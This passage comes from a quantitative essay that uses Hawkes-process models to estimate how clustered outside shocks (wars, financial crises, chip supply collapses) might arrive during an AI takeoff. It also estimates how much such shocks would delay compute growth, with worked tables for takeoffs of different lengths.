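When the branching ratio is 1 or more, there is no stable long-run rate to hold fixed, but a ten-year forecast is still possible. *Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes* (Daw and Pender, 2017) gives formulas for the expected number of shocks over any period, including in these cases. With a background rate of 0.1 shocks per year, no lingering effects from earlier shocks, and effects that halve in eight months (β = 1 per year), the expected number of shocks over ten years is 1.8 at a ratio of 0.5, 6 at a ratio of 1, and 14 at a ratio of 1.2. Ten years is too short for the growth at the higher ratios to make these numbers implausibly large.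 The chance of no shock in the decade is 37% at all three ratios.

### When the decade doesn't start quietly

Forecasters usually have some idea of what has just happened, so they can relax the convenient assumption of a quiet start. If a shock occurs the day before the takeoff begins and n = 0.5, it directly triggers 0.5 shocks on average. Each of those starts a cluster averaging two shocks, including itself, so the initial shock adds one expected shock to the decade. In general, it adds n/(1 − n) expected shocks, which is 0.25 when n = 0.2 and 4 when n = 0.8.

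The generalised Poisson formula still works with θ = μT + n, because the shock's direct offspring start clusters just as background shocks do. With θ = 1.5, the chance of no shock falls from 37% to 22% and the chance of six or more rises from 9.4% to 17%. Koops, Saxena and colleagues (2017) point out in *Infinite-server queues with Hawkes input* that any raised starting rate can be treated this way, as if it came from one more past event.

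For an exponential kernel, the exact chance of no shock in T years follows from a formula that Laub and colleagues give for the accumulated rate. If the rate starts at λ_0,

P(no shock) = exp(−μT − (λ_0 − μ)(1 − e^(−βT))/β)

A takeoff starting in December 2026 would be an example, because the war in the Middle East that began early that year was still going on. If we count the war as a shock whose effect has been fading at β = 1 per year since the first day, it still adds about 0.5 expected shocks to the next ten years, and the chance of no further shock is 29%. If its effect only starts to fade when the fighting stops, we should treat the war as if it had just begun, and the chance is at most 22%.

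When there is no obvious recent shock, financial markets might help to estimate the starting rate. Nowotny used the VIX, an index based on the price of insurance against falls in the US stock market. In his model, the VIX's value in June 2007 corresponds to the background rate of 0.045 disasters a year, and its peak in November 2008 corresponds to 1.36 a year. With his parameters, Daw and Pender's formula gives about 0.1 expected disasters in the two years after June 2007 and 2.3 in the two years after November 2008.

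No similar disaster had followed by the time he wrote in early 2011. The model gives about a 14% chance of two years without one from that peak, so the calm doesn't refute the model. But investors may have been more frightened than the risk justified, so a high price for insurance is better treated as a warning sign than as an estimate of the risk.

### How long the effects last

If a shock raises the rate for years, some of the shocks it triggers arrive after the takeoff. Even with β = 1, clusters that begin shortly before the end of the decade often continue past it. In the next table, the branching ratio stays at 0.5 and the background rate at 0.1.

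| Time for a shock's effect to halve | Expected shocks, quiet start | 6 or more, quiet start | None, quiet start | None, typical start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 2.0 | 9.4% | 37% | 37% |
| 8 months (β = 1) | 1.8 | about 7% | 37% | 34% |
| 3.5 years (β = 0.2) | 1.4 | about 2.5% | 37% | 26% |

For the two longer memories, the chance of six or more shocks is an approximation. It uses the generalised Poisson formula with θ = 1 and a lower value of n, chosen to give the correct expected number. With β = 1, this also gives almost exactly the right variance, 5.8.

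Instead of a quiet start, the last column assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about recent events, so the starting rate is drawn from its long-run distribution. With an effect that halves in 3.5 years, this lowers the chance of an undisturbed decade from 37% to 26%.

High branching ratios also lengthen the memory, because triggered shocks keep raising the rate after the first shock's effect has faded. At a ratio of 0.8 with β = 1, the expected number of shocks after a quiet start is 1.3 instead of 2. The figures for that ratio in the earlier tables are therefore reliable only if triggering happens within weeks or a few months.

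The kernel in *A Fractional Hawkes process* (2020) is an extreme case. In one version, with time measured in years, half of a shock's direct offspring arrive within about seven months, much as with β = 1, but 17% arrive after more than ten years. With a branching ratio of 0.5 and a quiet start, the expected number of shocks in the decade is 1.6. The average rate reaches 0.17 shocks a year after ten years and only 0.19 after a century. Using the long-run rate of 0.2 from the first day would overestimate the expected number of shocks in the decade by more than a quarter.

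### Shorter takeoffs

Ten years is a long takeoff by current standards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) both use the AI Futures Project's estimate of 18 months at full speed, counted from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That period starts later than takeoff as defined here, so the 18 months and the ten years are not directly comparable.

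The table assumes a long-run rate of 0.2 a year and, in the clustered model, a ratio of 0.5 and β = 1.

| Length of takeoff | No shock: independent | No shock: clustered, quiet start | No shock: clustered, just after a shock | Expected shocks: quiet start | Expected shocks: just after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 74% | 86% | 58% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 years | 67% | 82% | 53% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
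| 5 years | 37% | 61% | 37% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 14% | 37% | 22% | 1.8 | 2.8 |

A recent shock more than triples the expected number of further shocks over two years, but raises it by only about half over ten. For a two-year takeoff, a forecaster should therefore give more weight to current conditions than to the long-run average. A model that treats shocks as independent would overstate the risk in calm conditions and understate it just after a war began.

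A fast takeoff leaves little time for outside shocks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days. At 0.2 shocks a year, the chance of a shock in a given week is about 0.4%.

Forecasters disagree about how likely such compression is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. AI experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who have good records on general questions, gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Someone who is unsure how long the takeoff will last should calculate the risk for each possible length and then average the results. If two years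 and ten years are equally likely, this gives a 59% chance of no shock after a quiet start, whereas using the average length of six years would give 55%.

### War, crisis and supply collapse in the same decade

The same method works for the earlier example with three kinds of shock. Its invented background rates add up to 0.12 a year, so the chance of no shock in ten years after a quiet start is e^(−1.2), or 30%. The long-run rates, which include triggered shocks, add up to about 0.225 a year. If shocks occurred independently at those rates, the chance of no shock in ten years would be only 11%.

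To find the chance that a particular kind of shock occurs, we need the probability that a cluster contains none of that kind. For example, let x_j be the chance that a cluster beginning with a shock of kind j contains no war. It is zero if j is a war, and otherwise

x_j = exp(−Σ_i G_ij (1 − x_i))

because none of the shock's direct offspring may begin a cluster that contains a war. Solving these equations and adding up over the decade, again with a short memory, gives the following results.

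| Event within ten years | Independent, same long-run rates | With triggering |
|---|---|---|
| At least one war | 33% | 29% |
| At least one financial crisis | 57% | 44% |
| At least one supply collapse | 64% | 53% |
| At least one crisis and one collapse | 36% | 31% |
| At least one of all three | 12% | 16% |

Triggering lowers the chance of a decade with both a crisis and a collapse, even though wars often cause the two together. This is because holding the long-run rates fixed leaves fewer background crises and collapses, so more decades have neither. But triggering raises the chance that all three kinds of shock occur in the same decade. If we held the background rates fixed instead, that chance would be 3% without triggering and 16% with it.

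A war at the start of the takeoff changes the forecast much more than the choice between these models does. It raises the chance of at least one crisis and one collapse in the decade from 31% to 54%. In the independent model, the chance would stay at 36%.

None of these probabilities requires the shocks to overlap. The chance that their effects also coincide is lower.

### How much time one shock costs

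*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives a simple rule for converting shocks into delay. Its two equations, combined with the steady growth of recent years, imply that the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power. A shock that halves compute growth for a year therefore halves that year's progress, delaying it by half a year. Part of the loss comes later, because algorithmic progress takes some months to slow after growth in experiments does.

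The rule assumes that companies don't catch up afterwards by buying chips faster than planned. It also assumes that computing power, rather than research labour, limits progress in algorithms. The second assumption rules out a takeoff in which AI speeds up its own research without needing more hardware.

In Gan's model, AI can speed up research, and a shock causes a shorter delay. The speed of research depends on the current AI's capability and the square root of research compute. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year, not counting the gains from better AI. If a shock halves compute growth for the first year of the 18-month takeoff, research capacity grows by 41% in that year instead of 100%. The takeoff then takes 21.3 months, a delay of 3.3 months instead of six.

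The delay is smaller because research continues with the computing power companies already have, and the takeoff ends before the chip shortage has its full effect. A shock that starts after twelve months delays the end by only about half a month. Even if compute stopped growing for the first year, the delay would be about seven months.

We use half a year per shock below because it is easy to scale. It is a reasonable starting point for a ten-year takeoff that depends on hardware, but it is too high for a short takeoff driven by AI research.

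### When shocks overlap

Three separate shocks that each halve compute growth for a year eliminate a total of 1.5 years of normal growth. If all three happen at once and their effects multiply, growth falls to an eighth of normal for one year, a loss of 0.875 years. The second and third shocks do less damage because there is less growth left to lose.

Queueing theory offers a way to count overlapping shocks. Daw and Pender, and also Koops and colleagues, study customers who arrive according to a Hawkes process and are all served immediately. If each customer is a shock and the service time is how long its effects last, the number of customers present is the number of shocks still in effect. When every shock's effects last exactly one year, this is the number of shocks in the past year.

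With a ratio of 0.5, β = 1 and a long-run rate of 0.2, at least one shock is in effect 14% of the time, compared with 18% if shocks are independent. Two or more are in effect 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.8%. An average decade therefore has about 17 months with some disruption instead of 22, but nearly five months of compound disruption instead of two.

If the shocks' effects multiply, the average loss per decade is 0.83 years with clustering and 0.95 years without it. If all the shocks in a cluster happened at the same moment, the average loss would fall to 0.62 years. Clustering therefore reduces the average loss, and tighter clusters reduce it more, as long as combined effects are no worse than multiplicative.

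### When joint effects are worse

For clustering to increase the average delay, shocks that coincide must delay growth by more than the same shocks would separately. They must make the disruption last longer, destroy existing capacity, or use up a reserve that would have absorbed each of them alone. Stopping growth more completely isn't enough, because a total halt for one year delays growth by one year, which is less than the 1.5 years from three separate shocks.

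For example, if data centre builders hold a six-month stock of chips and need two years to rebuild it, two six-month blockades three years apart would not delay construction, but two in a row would delay it by six months.

Credit can run out in the same way. Suppose a chip shortage and a credit crisis together bankrupt a company that could have survived either one, and its unfinished data centres stand idle for two years while courts and creditors decide who owns them. If this happened to enough companies to stop compute growth, the two shocks would delay it by two years, compared with one year if they had struck separately.

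At a ratio of 0.5, the average cluster has two shocks, which would cause a total loss of one year if they were separate. If effects multiply, we lose 0.5 years to a single shock and 0.75 years to a simultaneous pair. For the average loss to reach one year per cluster, clusters of three or more shocks would have to cause a loss of about 2.7 years each. These clusters contain nearly five shocks on average, so this is only slightly more than the 2.4 years we would lose to the same number of separate shocks.

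The last table compares three rules for combining effects, assuming that all the shocks in a cluster happen together. This assumption makes the differences between the rules as large as possible.

| Rule for simultaneous shocks | Cost of three at once | Mean delay per decade: independent | Mean delay per decade: clustered | Chance of losing 3 years or more: independent | Chance of losing 3 years or more: clustered |
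|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects multiply | 0.875 years | 0.95 years | 0.62 years | at most 1.7% | at most 1.9% |
| Each shock still costs half a year | 1.5 years | 1.0 year | 1.0 year | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Three or more at once cost 4 years, otherwise effects multiply | 4 years | about 1.0 year | about 1.3 years | about 3% | about 19% |

If effects multiply, very large clusters pose almost no danger. A cluster of any size causes less than a year of delay, so a three-year delay requires at least four clusters in one decade. The second rule would apply if, for example, the same engineers had to repair the damage from one shock before starting on the next. In that case, clustering leaves the mean delay unchanged but makes a three-year delay more than five times as likely.

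Under the third rule, the mean delay rises by about a quarter, but the chance of losing at least three years rises about sixfold. The four-year loss is invented, but it isn't extreme for a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip plants, which would take at least three years to replace. About one cluster in five contains three or more shocks, and these clusters would cause about two thirds of the average delay. A planner who budgets for the mean would set aside 1.3 years, which is more than most decades would need but far too little for the worst ones.
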